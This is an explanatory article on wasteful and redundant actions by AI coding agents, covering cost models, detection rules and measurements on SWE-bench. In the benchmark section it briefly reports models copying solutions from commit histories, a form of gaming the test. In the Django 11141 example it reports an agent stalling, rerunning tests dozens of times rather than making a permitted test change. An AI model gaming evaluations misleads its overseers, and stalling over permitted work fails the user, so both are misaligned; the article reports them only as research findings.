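# Wasteful and redundant actions by coding agents, and what they show about competence

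## How a coding agent works and what a wasted step costs

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software task by repeatedly choosing an action, such as reading a file or running a test, and seeing the result. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. A developer gives the agent the code and a bug report or feature request, and the agent searches the code, edits it, runs tests and then reports that the job is finished.

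Coding agents take many unnecessary actions. They reopen files they have already read, write a test script that nearly copies the last one, or run the same tests twice with no edit in between. An action is redundant if it neither changes the code nor returns information missing from the text currently available to the agent. It is wasteful if its cost exceeds the benefit one could have expected at the time. A long search through unread files for a very unlikely bug is wasteful but not redundant, because it returns new information. The bills have grown large enough to attract study. Uber reportedly used up its annual budget for AI coding in four months, according to *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

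### The cycle of call, action and result

A program called the harness (or "scaffold" in many papers) supplies the model's tools and instructions and manages its context. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that OpenAI's harness runs. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, facts about the environment such as the working directory, and the user's request. The model then returns either a closing message to the user or a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message with no tool call. The model's output therefore determines when the cycle stops, within any limit the harness sets. Hu and colleagues, for example,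 capped spending at three or five dollars per task.

In this design the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. It works from the context, the text that the harness sends at each call, which normally includes the whole run so far. Every model has a maximum number of tokens (word fragments) that it can handle in one call, so when a Codex conversation passes a threshold, the harness compacts it by replacing the history with a shorter list of items. A file that the agent read before compaction may then be missing from the context, and in that case reading it again is not redundant.

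Harnesses differ a great deal. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examined the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that they offer the model from 0 to 37 tools and use seven compaction strategies. Mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal harness used in many experiments, lets the model work only through shell commands, while Claude Code has dedicated tools for reading and editing files. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) compared harnesses on matched tasks, models and prompts, and found that Claude Code's fixed opening text was 12 to 15 times as long as that of PI.DEV, a leaner harness. Because this text is sent with every call, it sets a minimum cost for even the most trivial step.

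After a run, researchers study its trajectory, which is the full record of the model's messages, its actions and their results, in order. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) describes each step as an action, such as a file edit or a shell command, and the observation that came back, such as the command's output. Many trajectories also include token counts for each call, which researchers can use to calculate costs. An agent's reasons are harder to recover than its actions, so a trajectory can show that an agent read the same function twice but not why. Weinberger and Hozez left Claude Sonnet 5 out of their analysis of reasoning because their data did not contain that model's reasoning text.

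### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

Most of the measurements come from two collections of tasks derived from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark built from resolved issues in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the text of an issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and must produce a patch. Hidden tests then grade the patch. They include tests that fail on the old code and should pass after the fix, as well as tests that already passed and must still pass. The resolve rate is the share of tasks for which the final patch passes all the hidden tests. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

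*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) is newer and harder than SWE-bench Verified. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 code repositories in several languages, and 731 of the tasks are public. The reference solutions average 107 lines across about four files. The same team found that 161 of the 500 tasks in Verified need a change of only one or two lines.

Audits have found flaws in both benchmarks. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified, for reasons it gave in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Its reviewers had examined 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently and found material flaws in at least 59.4 percent of them, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could also reproduce the reference fix, or details of the problem statement, for some tasks, so those tasks had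 been in the models' training data. OpenAI recommended Pro instead, but later that year, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30 percent of Pro's tasks are broken and retracted the recommendation. An independent audit on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15 to 24 percent are unsolvable. The analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

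These problems affect some findings about waste more than others. Counts of repeated actions are fairly reliable even with a bad test suite, because an agent that reads the same 80 lines twice has repeated itself whether or not its patch passes. Comparisons between successful and failed runs are less reliable, because some of the "failures" are correct patches that a flawed test rejected. Contamination probably biases the results as well, since a model that has partly memorized the fix has less need to search for it, and its trajectory may show less waste than it would on unfamiliar code. The tasks are also short compared with what agents now attempt. Attempts at the 20 tasks of *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software jobs, average 27.2 million tokens, while *FlowPlan* (Sepidband, Shin and colleagues, 2026) measured 3.7 million per issue for Claude Code with the small model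 Claude Haiku 4.5 on Pro.

### What a run costs

Providers charge by the token, and they charge more for output, which the model generates one token at a time, than for input. The harness re-sends the history at every call, so to avoid processing the same text again, providers keep a prompt cache, a store of text already processed. The cache makes re-sending the same opening text cheaper but not free. Bolin stresses that the match must be exact from the first token onwards, so Codex adds to the end of the prompt where it can instead of changing earlier text. For example, if the user changes the working directory during a run, the harness appends a message about it. An early bug made Codex list certain tools in an inconsistent order, which broke the match.

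Weinberger and Hozez write the cost of a run as a sum over its calls:

cost = Σ over calls (uncached input × its price + cache reads × their price + cache writes × their price + output × its price)

A further term covers any fee for using a tool, and it is zero for local commands. Anthropic's documentation page *Prompt caching* lists the four prices. Writing text to the cache costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price if the entry lasts five minutes and 2 times if it lasts an hour. Reading it back costs a tenth of the input price on most models, a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2. Output costs five times as much as input.

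Cache reads are cheap, but they made up 98 percent of the 3.7 million tokens that Sepidband and colleagues measured. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) split runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Verified into five phases, from setup to final checks, and found that cache reads were the largest item in every phase, in both tokens and dollars. Within a single run, cache reads formed a slowly rising base, with spikes on top when an action brought new material into the context, such as opening a file or running a test. Anthropic charged a tenth of the input price for cache reads on that model. If it charged a twentieth or a fortieth, they would make up a smaller share of the cost.

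### One needless read, early and late

Suppose the fixed opening text is 10,000 tokens, each step, wasted or not, adds 1,000, and the run takes 50 calls. That length is realistic, since the four combinations of harness and model that Hu and colleagues studied averaged between 30 and 78 steps on Verified. The first call sends 10,000 tokens and the last sends 59,000. Together, the 50 calls send 1,725,000 tokens, of which only 59,000 are distinct. Doubling the run to 100 calls would raise the total to 5,950,000, nearly three and a half times as much, because later calls are longer. Bolin describes this growth as quadratic and notes that caching makes the computation linear. Caching reduces the bill less than the computation, because cached tokens still cost something each time they are sent. If cache reads cost a tenth of the normal input price and cache writes cost 1.25 times the normal price,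 the input for the 50-call run costs as much as 240,000 tokens at full price, a saving of about 86 percent.

If the agent makes a needless read at step 10 that returns 2,000 tokens, the harness re-sends those tokens in 40 later calls, which adds 80,000 input tokens. The same read at step 45 adds 10,000, an eighth as many, because only five calls remain.

The read also needed its own model call, which had to include the whole context so far. That was 19,000 tokens at step 10 and 54,000 at step 45, so this part of the cost, unlike the previous one, is higher when the read comes later.

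| Extra input, in tokens at full price | Read at step 10 | Read at step 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Result re-sent in later calls | 80,000 | 10,000 |
| Context sent with the extra call | 19,000 | 54,000 |
| Total without a cache | 99,000 | 64,000 |
| Total with all of it at a tenth of the price | 9,900 | 6,400 |
| The same, with the result's first sending as a cache write | 12,200 | 8,700 |

The early read still adds more input than the late one, but now about one and a half times as much instead of eight times. Suppose a run has N calls and an opening text of F tokens, and each ordinary step adds a tokens. A wasted step at position j that returns w tokens then adds F + a(j − 1) + w(N − j) tokens of input. Moving the step one place later adds a and removes w. A wasted step therefore adds more input early in the run if it returns more text than an ordinary step, as reading a large file usually does.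 A repeated test that prints a single line adds more input late in the run.

The model also has to write the request. If that takes 200 tokens, it costs as much as another 1,000 input tokens, whether at step 10 or step 45. At Claude Opus 5.5 prices, the extra input costs only about 2.9 cents at step 10 and 2.2 cents at step 45. These amounts become noticeable when an agent makes such reads several times per task, over thousands of tasks.

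Two details can change these figures substantially. First, a model may request several tools in one reply, so a needless read requested alongside a useful one needs no extra call, and its only cost comes from keeping its result in the later context. Second, Anthropic's standard cache entry expires five minutes after the start of the last request that used it. If the wasted step at position 45 is a test suite that runs for six minutes, the cache will have expired by the next call, which must write the entire context again. This adds a cost equal to 62,000 full-price tokens, about seven times the total for an ordinary wasted step at that point. The one-hour cache avoids this but makes every cache write more expensive.

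Hu and colleagues price the wasted actions in their trajectories similarly. They count the tokens in an action's reasoning, command and output, charge the generated tokens at the output price, and add an input or cache charge for each later call that includes the action's tokens. This rule leaves out the older context that the extra call had to re-read. In the example with caching, it would count 10,300 of the 12,200 tokens at step 10 but only 3,300 of the 8,700 at step 45. Their estimates of the wasted share of cost are therefore probably too low where the wasted action had its own call, especially near the end of a run.

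Sepidband and colleagues describe a real case about as long as the example. On one SWE-bench Pro issue, ordinary Claude Code and a version with their planning tool both identified the right file on the second call, and both resolved the issue. The ordinary version used 50 calls and 2.70 million tokens. The version with the planning tool used 17 calls and 0.53 million tokens, or about a third of the calls and a fifth of the tokens. Tokens fell more than calls because each call also included less history.

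The benchmark gives these two runs the same score. Is the longer run evidence that its agent understood the code or the task less well, or could an equally able agent with worse tools have produced it? If we count cost when judging what an agent can do, for instance by dividing the average cost of a run by its chance of success, how much would the current rankings change?

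## How redundant actions are defined and detected

One of the two Claude Code runs above took 33 more calls than the other. The totals do not show whether the extra calls were repeats, dead ends or careful checks. To find out, researchers need a definition of an unnecessary action and a program that can apply it to thousands of trajectories.

### Repeated, redundant and wasteful actions

An action is repeated if the agent has already taken the same or nearly the same action in the run. Whether it is also redundant depends on the state of the code and what is still in the agent's context. If an agent reads a function, edits it and reads it again, the second read is not redundant, because the text has changed. Rereading text that was lost when the context was compacted is not redundant either, but it looks redundant in the log, which still holds both results.

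Hu and colleagues describe a less obvious case. At step 40 of a run on a Django issue, Mini-SWE-agent tried to change a function with the command-line editor sed, and the edit failed without an error message. At step 41 the agent read the function again, saw that it was unchanged and applied the edit with a Python script. Their detector flags step 41 because step 29 had already returned the same lines. But the read at step 41 was not redundant, because the agent learned from it that the edit had failed.

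A redundant action may also be worthwhile. On a Matplotlib issue, an agent read 13 lines at step 194 that it had already read at step 22. If a model makes poor use of text that far back in its context, rereading so few lines can be sensible.

Waste is harder to detect because a log does not show what benefit the agent could have expected from an action. *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (Zhuo and Liu, 2026) points out that a log also does not show which evidence the agent trusted. Some studies therefore judge actions in hindsight. *ET-Agent* (2026) gives a language model the trajectory and the correct answer, and defines a call as redundant if its result repeats earlier content, goes unused later or does not contribute to the final answer. This definition merges redundancy with waste. It also treats every check that rules out a file as redundant, even if the file was a likely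 place for the bug.

### Detection rules and their thresholds

Most detectors look only for patterns that a program can find in the log. They first have to translate each harness's commands into a common set of labels. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceProbe, which sorts actions into nine types, such as file read, search and file write. Hu and colleagues use 18 labels. *DeLoop* (2026) needs no labels because it looks only for exact repeats.

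| Pattern | Source | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat | *DeLoop* | The same call with the same arguments returns the same output as at an earlier step |
| Search loop | Shu and colleagues | At least 10 searches or file reads in a row, with no file write and no test or other validation command |
| Re-read churn | Shu and colleagues | At least 3 reads of one file within 10 actions, with no write to it in between |
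| Redundant search | Shu and colleagues | The same query at least twice within 10 actions |
| Tool oscillation | Shu and colleagues | At least 2 read–write–read cycles on one file in which the write failed or a later write replaced it |
| Subsumed retrieval | Hu and colleagues | A retrieval of at least 5 non-empty lines, all of which one earlier retrieval had returned |
| Similar script generation | Hu and colleagues | A script of at least 5 lines whose line overlap with an earlier script is at least 0.60 |
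| Test re-execution | Hu and colleagues | Several runs of the same tests with no patch in between; all but the last count |

The four TraceProbe rules do not compare the text that tool calls return. The re-read churn rule checks only file names, so an agent that reads three different parts of a long file triggers it. This weakness may matter more with newer models. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) found that, in a generic harness, Claude Opus 4.6 used a command that prints a chosen range of lines for 6.9 percent of its reads, while Opus 5 did so for 57.7 percent. The search loop rule detects possible waste rather than redundancy, since ten reads of ten new files trigger it.

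Subsumed retrieval compares the text, which avoids the problem with long files. But the rule also counts reads by subagents. Claude Code often sends a subagent to explore the code, and the subagent returns a summary. If the main agent then opens one of the same files, the detector finds the subagent's earlier read and flags the new one. The system as a whole has read the text twice, but the main agent had not seen it before. About half of the subsumed retrievals in Claude Code were of this kind.

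Hu and colleagues compare scripts using Jaccard similarity, the number of lines two scripts share divided by the number of distinct lines across both. Two 20-line scripts with 15 lines in common have 25 distinct lines and score 0.60, the threshold for a near-copy. The team chose this threshold after inspecting 20 pairs of scripts per configuration, because lower values often matched generic boilerplate. Running a near-copy usually does return new information. In one Django run, Claude Code wrote four versions of a test script, and the changes fixed faults such as a missing database table. The waste was the output tokens used to write out the 21 shared lines each time.

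The rule for tests ignores the launch command and any output filter, so it counts a failed attempt to start the tests as a run. In the same Django run, Claude Code made eight failed attempts to launch one test module before it found the project's own test runner. On a SymPy issue, another agent ran a test eight times in nine steps with different filters, looking for the cause of two errors. Hu and colleagues call such reruns "locally reasonable". Their rule also flags every run except the last, so it counts the run that first revealed a failure as waste, but not a final run that added nothing. Keeping the last run instead of the first doesn't change the number of flags, but it can change their estimated cost, because an early result stays in the context for longer.

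*ProcCtrlBench* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2026) defines a duplicate step as a tool call very similar to a previous one, with no substantive change of state between them. It defines a tool call chain as a local cycle of calls, such as A, B, A, B. A program scores each pattern, compares the score with a threshold, and then exempts validation reruns, commands whose output varies over time, and intended batch jobs. Removing the exemptions increased false alarms for duplicate steps.

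### One run through four detectors

The following invented run shows how much the rules can differ. Between steps 13 and 14, the harness compacts the history and drops the contents of forms.py.

| Step | Action | Search loop | Re-read churn | Subsumed retrieval | Test re-execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for "parse_date" | × | | | |
| 2 | Read dates.py, lines 1–80 | × | × | | |
| 3 | Read dates.py, lines 81–160 | × | × | | |
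| 4 | Read dates.py, lines 161–240 | × | × | | |
| 5 | Read forms.py, lines 1–60 | × | | | |
| 6 | Read utils.py, lines 1–50 | × | | | |
| 7 | Search for "timezone" | × | | | |
| 8 | Read settings.py, lines 1–40 | × | | | |
| 9 | Read test_dates.py, lines 1–90 | × | | | |
| 10 | Read dates.py, lines 100–120 | × | × | × | |
| 11 | Edit dates.py | | | | |
| 12 | Run test_dates, show last 5 lines: it fails | | | | × |
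| 13 | Run test_dates, show full output: the cause appears | | | | |
| 14 | Read forms.py, lines 1–60 | | | × | |
| 15 | Edit forms.py | | | | |
| 16 | Run test_dates: it passes | | | | |

Only step 10 is redundant, because the agent still had those lines from step 3. Three of the detectors flag it, but only subsumed retrieval does so because an earlier call had already returned the text. Re-read churn would have fired at step 4, even though the agent had by then read each line of dates.py only once. The agent could have read the whole file in one call, so reading it in pieces may be slightly wasteful, but it is not redundant.

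The detector flags step 14 wrongly because it compares results in the log without checking what remained in the context. The exact-repeat rule has the same flaw. It flags only step 14, and it misses step 10 because the agent asked for a different range of lines. Steps 12 and 13 were not redundant, because the agent learned from step 12 that its edit had not fixed the bug and from step 13 why it had not.

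### A run as a graph

*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) represents an agent's run as a graph. Each distinct combination of an action and its arguments is a node. Temporal edges connect the nodes in the order the agent visited them, so a repeated action adds an edge back to an existing node rather than creating a new one. Structural edges connect a directory to the files inside it and a file to the blocks of code inside it. A program also assigns each node to a phase: localization (finding the fault), patching or validation.

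For example, the small model Devstral fixed one Django issue in 15 steps using SWE-agent, an open-source harness. The run's graph has 14 temporal edges but only 13 nodes, because the agent repeated two steps when it retried a failed edit and reopened a file. The loop count is the number of such returns. Liu and colleagues note that the count alone cannot show whether a return was useful, since an agent may have to repeat actions to solve a hard problem.

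The graphs cover 4,000 runs, with four models each attempting all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified in two harnesses, SWE-agent and OpenHands. Harder tasks generally produced larger graphs with more loops. For most models, unresolved runs also had larger graphs than resolved ones. Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest of the four, was an exception because it also explored widely and tested repeatedly on tasks it solved.

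The team reviewed a 15 percent sample by hand, split equally between resolved and unresolved runs, to decide which patterns were inefficient. They identified four inefficient patterns in localization and five in patching. One localization pattern, which they call scrolling, is viewing overlapping parts of a file. In one run the agent viewed lines 2820–2850, then 2827–2850, then 2827–2900. The rule for subsumed retrieval would flag the second view but not the third, although 24 of the third view's 74 lines were repeats. The patching patterns include edits that replace a string with itself and repeated failed edits. In the worst example, an agent issued 183 replacement commands for one file until it reached the cost limit.

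The reviewers' program detected patterns during validation, but the reviewers judged none of them inefficient. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, treat repeated tests as one of three main sources of waste. The two teams studied different agents and used different rules, but they also disagree about how much an extra test is worth.

Liu and colleagues then used the graph to intervene during runs. When their monitor detected a loop, it deleted the latest step and prompted the agent to summarize the failure and choose one decisive next step. It sent other messages when the agent skipped phases or stagnated for a long time. They tested this with three models on 86 cases where such problems had appeared in at least two of three ordinary reruns. The resolve rate rose from 11.8 to 35.3 percent with DeepSeek-R1, from 8.7 to 21.7 percent with DeepSeek-V3 and from 10.9 to 17.8 percent with Devstral. Average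 run length fell by about 30 percent with the two DeepSeek models and 60 percent with Devstral.

These gains are probably overstated. An ordinary case counted as resolved only if all of its problematic reruns succeeded, which is a stricter standard than a single monitored run has to meet. The frequency of loops also fell by more than 90 percent, but part of that decline occurred only because the monitor removes looping steps from the record.

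### How reliable the labels are

Every rule that depends on action types inherits the errors of the program that assigns them. Badertdinov and Golubev audited one such program, a rule-based parser they had applied to 143,209 trajectories. They took 500 actions from runs they had not used to develop the parser and asked six frontier models to label them without seeing its output. A label became the reference if at least five models agreed on it. The parser matched the reference for 82.4 percent of main operations, such as searching, reading or testing. It matched less often on whether the target was a test file (77.0 percent) and on whether the agent had created, edited or deleted something (68.8 percent).

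The sample deliberately included many rare and ambiguous commands, so accuracy on ordinary actions may be higher, but the six models may share mistakes that a human would catch. The audit checked only single labels, while most detectors need a sequence of them. If each label were right 82.4 percent of the time and errors were independent, all ten labels in a search loop would be right only 14 percent of the time. The rule is more robust than this in practice, because confusing a search with a read does not affect the result. But if the parser labels one read in the middle of a 12-step loop as a test, it splits the loop into two pieces that are both too short to count.

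Hu and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to label any step that their rules could not. These steps made up 7.26 percent of the total, but the share was 31.17 percent in Mini-SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and less than 2 percent in each of the other three configurations. Some of the differences they report between configurations could therefore come from the labelling.

He and colleagues compared their detectors with human judgment. Two annotators independently reviewed 200 runs, and a third settled disagreements. The first two reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 on duplicate steps (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect), so people can agree fairly well on whether a step is a duplicate if they may consider the circumstances. On tool call chains they reached 0.66. According to the annotators, 86 percent of the runs that the detector flagged for duplicate steps had them, and the detector found 85 percent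 of all runs with duplicate steps. For tool call chains, the figures were 79 and 76 percent. These results cover all 200 runs, including 80 used to tune the thresholds, so performance on new runs is probably somewhat lower.

### Why shares from different studies cannot be compared

In the invented run, the search-loop rule flags 63 percent of the steps, re-read churn 25 percent, subsumed retrieval 13 percent and test re-execution 6 percent. If the measure were instead the share of runs with at least one flag, the result would be 100 percent for all four.

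*CARE-PO* (2026) measured redundant tool calls on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants, in two ways. A strict rule, which required the same tool, similar arguments and a nearly identical result, flagged 1,307 of 7,964 calls (16 percent). A language model used as a judge labeled 61.0 percent of the base model's calls removable. These included almost every call that the rule flagged, so most of the difference comes from calls that the judge labeled unnecessary but that were not near-duplicates.

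Studies also differ in what they count. *TraceLite* (2026) found that 41.75 percent of the outputs returned to an agent on SWE-bench Verified overlapped with another output in the same run. This measure counts the first, necessary read as well as the repeat. Of the reads in the invented run, it would include steps 3, 5, 10 and 14, twice as many as subsumed retrieval would. Hu and colleagues also report shares of cost, in which one test with a long output can outweigh several short reads.

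The share of runs with at least one flag rises with run length, even if agents repeat themselves equally often. If every step had a 2 percent chance of triggering a detector, about 45 percent of 30-step runs would contain a flag, compared with 79 percent of 78-step runs. Shu and colleagues chose several of their detection thresholds on SWE-bench Verified, and they advise checking them again before drawing conclusions from another benchmark. Comparisons are safest within a study that applies one detector to the same tasks and changes only the model or only the harness.

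## How often agents repeat reads, scripts, tests and failed steps

Hu and colleagues compared four combinations of harness and model. They took the oldest tasks from each project in SWE-bench Verified, 300 in all, and each combination attempted each task once, producing 1,200 trajectories. One combination was Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its main model and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 for subagents. The other three were Mini-SWE-agent with Sonnet 4.6, MiniMax-M3 or Qwen-3.5 Plus. This made it possible to compare two harnesses with the same main model, and three models in the same harness. All four combinations were fairly capable, resolving 66 to 77 percent of the tasks.

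### Rereads, near-copied scripts and repeated tests

The team counted rereads (subsumed retrieval), near-copied scripts (similar script generation) and repeated tests (test re-execution). Agents did at least one of these in 79 to 98 percent of tasks, depending on the combination, and together these behaviors accounted for 6.86 to 22.75 percent of a task's cost.

| | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Mini-SWE-agent, Sonnet 4.6 | Mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax-M3 | Mini-SWE-agent, Qwen-3.5 Plus |
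|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one of the three | 79.0% | 97.3% | 98.0% | 96.7% |
| Subsumed retrieval: times per task | 2.15 | 3.45 | 5.14 | 6.37 |
| Subsumed retrieval: share of cost | 5.01% | 8.42% | 7.88% | 11.41% |
| Similar scripts: times per task | 0.43 | 2.54 | 4.29 | 3.20 |
| Similar scripts: share of cost | 1.02% | 9.57% | 8.85% | 7.91% |
| Test re-execution: times per task | 2.09 | 2.51 | 5.29 | 2.10 |
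| Test re-execution: share of cost | 0.83% | 3.17% | 5.39% | 3.43% |
| All three: times per task | 4.67 | 8.50 | 14.72 | 11.68 |
| All three: share of cost | 6.86% | 21.16% | 22.12% | 22.75% |

Rereading was the most widespread kind of repetition, occurring in 64 to 92 percent of tasks, compared with 50 to 83 percent for repeated tests and 21 to 68 percent for near-copied scripts. But in Mini-SWE-agent, near-copied scripts cost the most per occurrence, because the model has to write them and output costs more than input. With Sonnet 4.6, each near-copy accounted for an average of 3.8 percent of a task's cost, compared with 2.4 percent for a reread and 1.3 percent for a repeated test.

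With the same main model, flagged actions made up three times as large a share of the cost in Mini-SWE-agent as in Claude Code, largely because the two harnesses have different tools and instructions. Scripts accounted for more than half of that gap, while agents repeated tests at similar rates in both harnesses. Models also differed within Mini-SWE-agent. Qwen-3.5 Plus reread code nearly twice as often as Sonnet 4.6, and MiniMax-M3 repeated tests more than twice as often as either of the other two models.

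Small differences in the table may be due to chance, because each combination attempted each task only once. When the team later ran the same combinations three times on other tasks, the frequency of a behavior varied between runs by about 16 percent on average and by 44 percent at most. The frequencies also depend on the tasks. Claude Code reread code 2.15 times per task on these 300 tasks, but about once per task on the benchmark's 200 newer tasks.

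Agents reread a moderate amount of text. Claude Code read 1,032 lines per task, and the detector flagged 11 percent of them as rereads. Mini-SWE-agent with Sonnet 4.6 read 573 lines, but 17 percent were flagged as rereads. The highest share was 18 percent, with Qwen-3.5 Plus. These figures exclude reads that only partly overlap an earlier one.

### When the repeats occur and what they are for

Most rereads fall in the first half of a run, when agents do most of their searching. On one Astropy issue, for example, Qwen-3.5 Plus printed all 2,243 lines of a file at step 2 and then reread sections of 74, 79 and 47 lines at steps 3, 10 and 11. MiniMax-M3 had the longest runs, averaging 78 steps, and at least 52 percent of its rereads came ten or more steps after the original read. The earlier text was still in the context, but much other material had followed it.

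Near-copied scripts appear throughout a run because agents write scripts to reproduce a bug, to edit code and to check a fix. Agents often pass a short script to the Python interpreter without saving it. Of the near-copies run this way, 81 to 93 percent only printed a value or some other detail of the program's state. Scripts saved as files were more often tests with an explicit pass or fail condition or, in Mini-SWE-agent, programs for editing the source code.

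MiniMax-M3 wrote three versions of one of these editing scripts while working on a Matplotlib issue: patch.py at step 55, patch2.py at step 93 and patch3.py at step 113. Each opened a source file, replaced one string with another and saved the result. Only the strings differed, so a single script that took the file name and the two strings as parameters would have made all three edits. Agents often copied a script much sooner. Between 40 and 49 percent of near-copies came immediately after the script they resembled, usually with a minor revision.

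Repeated tests are most common in the middle and later parts of a run, after the agent has written a patch. Between 48 and 73 percent of them came directly after the previous run of the same test. Hu and colleagues associate these quick repeats with the agent not knowing how the project runs its tests, or with previous output that was cut off or unclear. They associate repeats separated by many steps with stalls, in which the agent keeps reconsidering the same diagnosis without changing the code. In Claude Code, fewer than 2 percent of repeats were ten or more steps apart, compared with 19 percent for MiniMax-M3 in Mini-SWE-agent.

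A minority of tasks accounts for many of the repeats. With MiniMax-M3, 50 of the 300 tasks had at least ten repeated test runs, while Claude Code had eight such tasks. Each Mini-SWE-agent combination wrote six or more near-copied scripts on 42 to 66 tasks, while Claude Code did so on two. An average of two or three repeats per task can therefore include many runs with no repeats and a few in which the agent is stuck.

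### A solved task with 17 percent of its cost flagged

All three behaviors can occur in a successful run, as they did with Django issue 13158, which also supplied some of the previous section's examples. Django, a framework for building websites, represents a database query as an object called a QuerySet. Calling none() on a QuerySet should give an empty result, but it didn't when the QuerySet combined several queries, for instance in a union. The task was to fix this.

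Claude Code first sent a subagent to explore the code. The main agent later read 20 lines of query.py and 85 lines of compiler.py, all of which the subagent had already read. These rereads made up 6.96 percent of the task's cost.

The agent also wrote four scripts, each 23 to 29 lines long, to reproduce the problem. Every script configured Django, set up a test database, created some data, built the queries and checked the result of none(). The four scripts shared 21 lines, and most of the changes between them dealt with errors:

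- The first changed the database setup, because earlier probes had failed on a missing table.
- The second changed the setup of the test environment.
- The third tested more kinds of combined query and replaced a call to count(), which Django had rejected for such queries.
- The fourth removed a default sort order that conflicted with the union.

Writing these near-copies took another 7.10 percent of the cost.

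Finally, the agent tried to run the project's own tests for combined queries. It ran Django's general test command eight times and got the same error each time because the command could not find the test module. The agent then looked at how Django organizes its tests, found a script called runtests.py and used it to run the module. All 31 tests passed. The eight failed attempts accounted for 3.19 percent of the cost, bringing the flagged total to 17.25 percent, about two and a half times the average for Claude Code.

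Only some of this was redundant. The 105 lines were new to the main agent, and each of the four scripts returned new information when it ran. The first failed test command showed that the general command did not work, but the seven after it returned an error already in the context. If all eight attempts cost about the same, the seven clearly redundant ones made up a little under 3 percent of the task's cost.

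### Repeated file actions across eight models

Bai and colleagues covered more models but used only one harness, OpenHands. They ran each of eight models four times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 16,000 runs in total. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder.

On average, Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. The gap remained on the 230 tasks that every model solved, so it was not simply because they had attempted harder problems. On these tasks, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 viewed and modified files less often than the models that used more tokens, and repeated fewer of these actions. Qwen3-Coder, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 took more file actions, and about half of those actions repeated an earlier one on the same file.

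The measure can count necessary actions as repeats, so the figure of one half does not show that half of the actions were unnecessary. It counts a second view of a file even if the agent looks at different lines or has edited the file since the first view. It also counts a fix that changes two functions in one file as a repeated modification. In the invented run in the previous section, four of the eleven file views and edits would count as repeats, although only one was redundant. The comparison between models is more informative than that figure, because the harness, tasks and measure were the same for all of them.

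Even with the same model, harness and task, the most expensive of a task's four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average. Repeated views and edits increased sharply from the cheapest runs to the most expensive, partly because a longer run gives an agent more chances to return to a file. But the same agent may solve a problem with few repeats on one attempt and many on the next, so the task alone doesn't determine how much an agent repeats itself.

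These models date from 2025 and have since been superseded. *TraceLite* reported that the newer GPT-5.6 Luna still produced overlapping text in 41.75 percent of its outputs in Mini-SWE-agent.

### Loops of failed steps and stalls

An agent can also get stuck repeating a step that does not bring it closer to a solution. *DeLoop* describes a task in which the small model Qwen3-8B had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. One tool found an unvisited server, and another marked a server as visited. The agent called the search tool three times without marking the server it had found, so it received the same coordinates each time.

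An agent may stall because it can't make a decision. Hu and colleagues describe a run on Django issue 11141 in which Sonnet 4.6, working in Mini-SWE-agent, applied a patch at step 66. The only test that then failed was checking for the old behavior that the issue asked to remove. The agent recognized that it could either update the outdated test, which was the right solution, or redesign the patch to preserve the old behavior. But it could not settle whether its instructions allowed it to change tests. It ran one test suite 22 times and another test 18 times without applying a new patch, until it reached its step limit and failed the task. It already had the test result it needed, and rerunning the tests could not clarify its instructions.

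He and colleagues estimated how common such patterns are. Their 200 cases consist of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 60 from TerminalBench, which tests work on the command line, and 40 from AndroidBench, which tests Android development. They used 11 combinations of model and agent product, including Claude Code and Codex. Four of their detectors concern inefficient use of tools:

| Pattern | Meaning | Share of cases flagged |
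|---|---|---|
| Duplicate step | A very similar call with no substantive change of state in between | 38% |
| Tool call chain | A local cycle, such as alternating between the same two calls or retrying one tool | 29% |
| Dead step | A step whose result affects no later message, command, edit or decision | 42% |
| Long chain | A run that keeps growing without being divided into stages or consolidating its progress | 55% |

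Each detector makes some errors, but false alarms and missed cases nearly cancel out. Adjusting for both with the team's reported accuracy figures gives rates of 38 percent for duplicate steps, 30 percent for tool call chains, 43 percent for dead steps and 53 percent for long chains. One run can show several of these patterns, so the percentages cannot be added.

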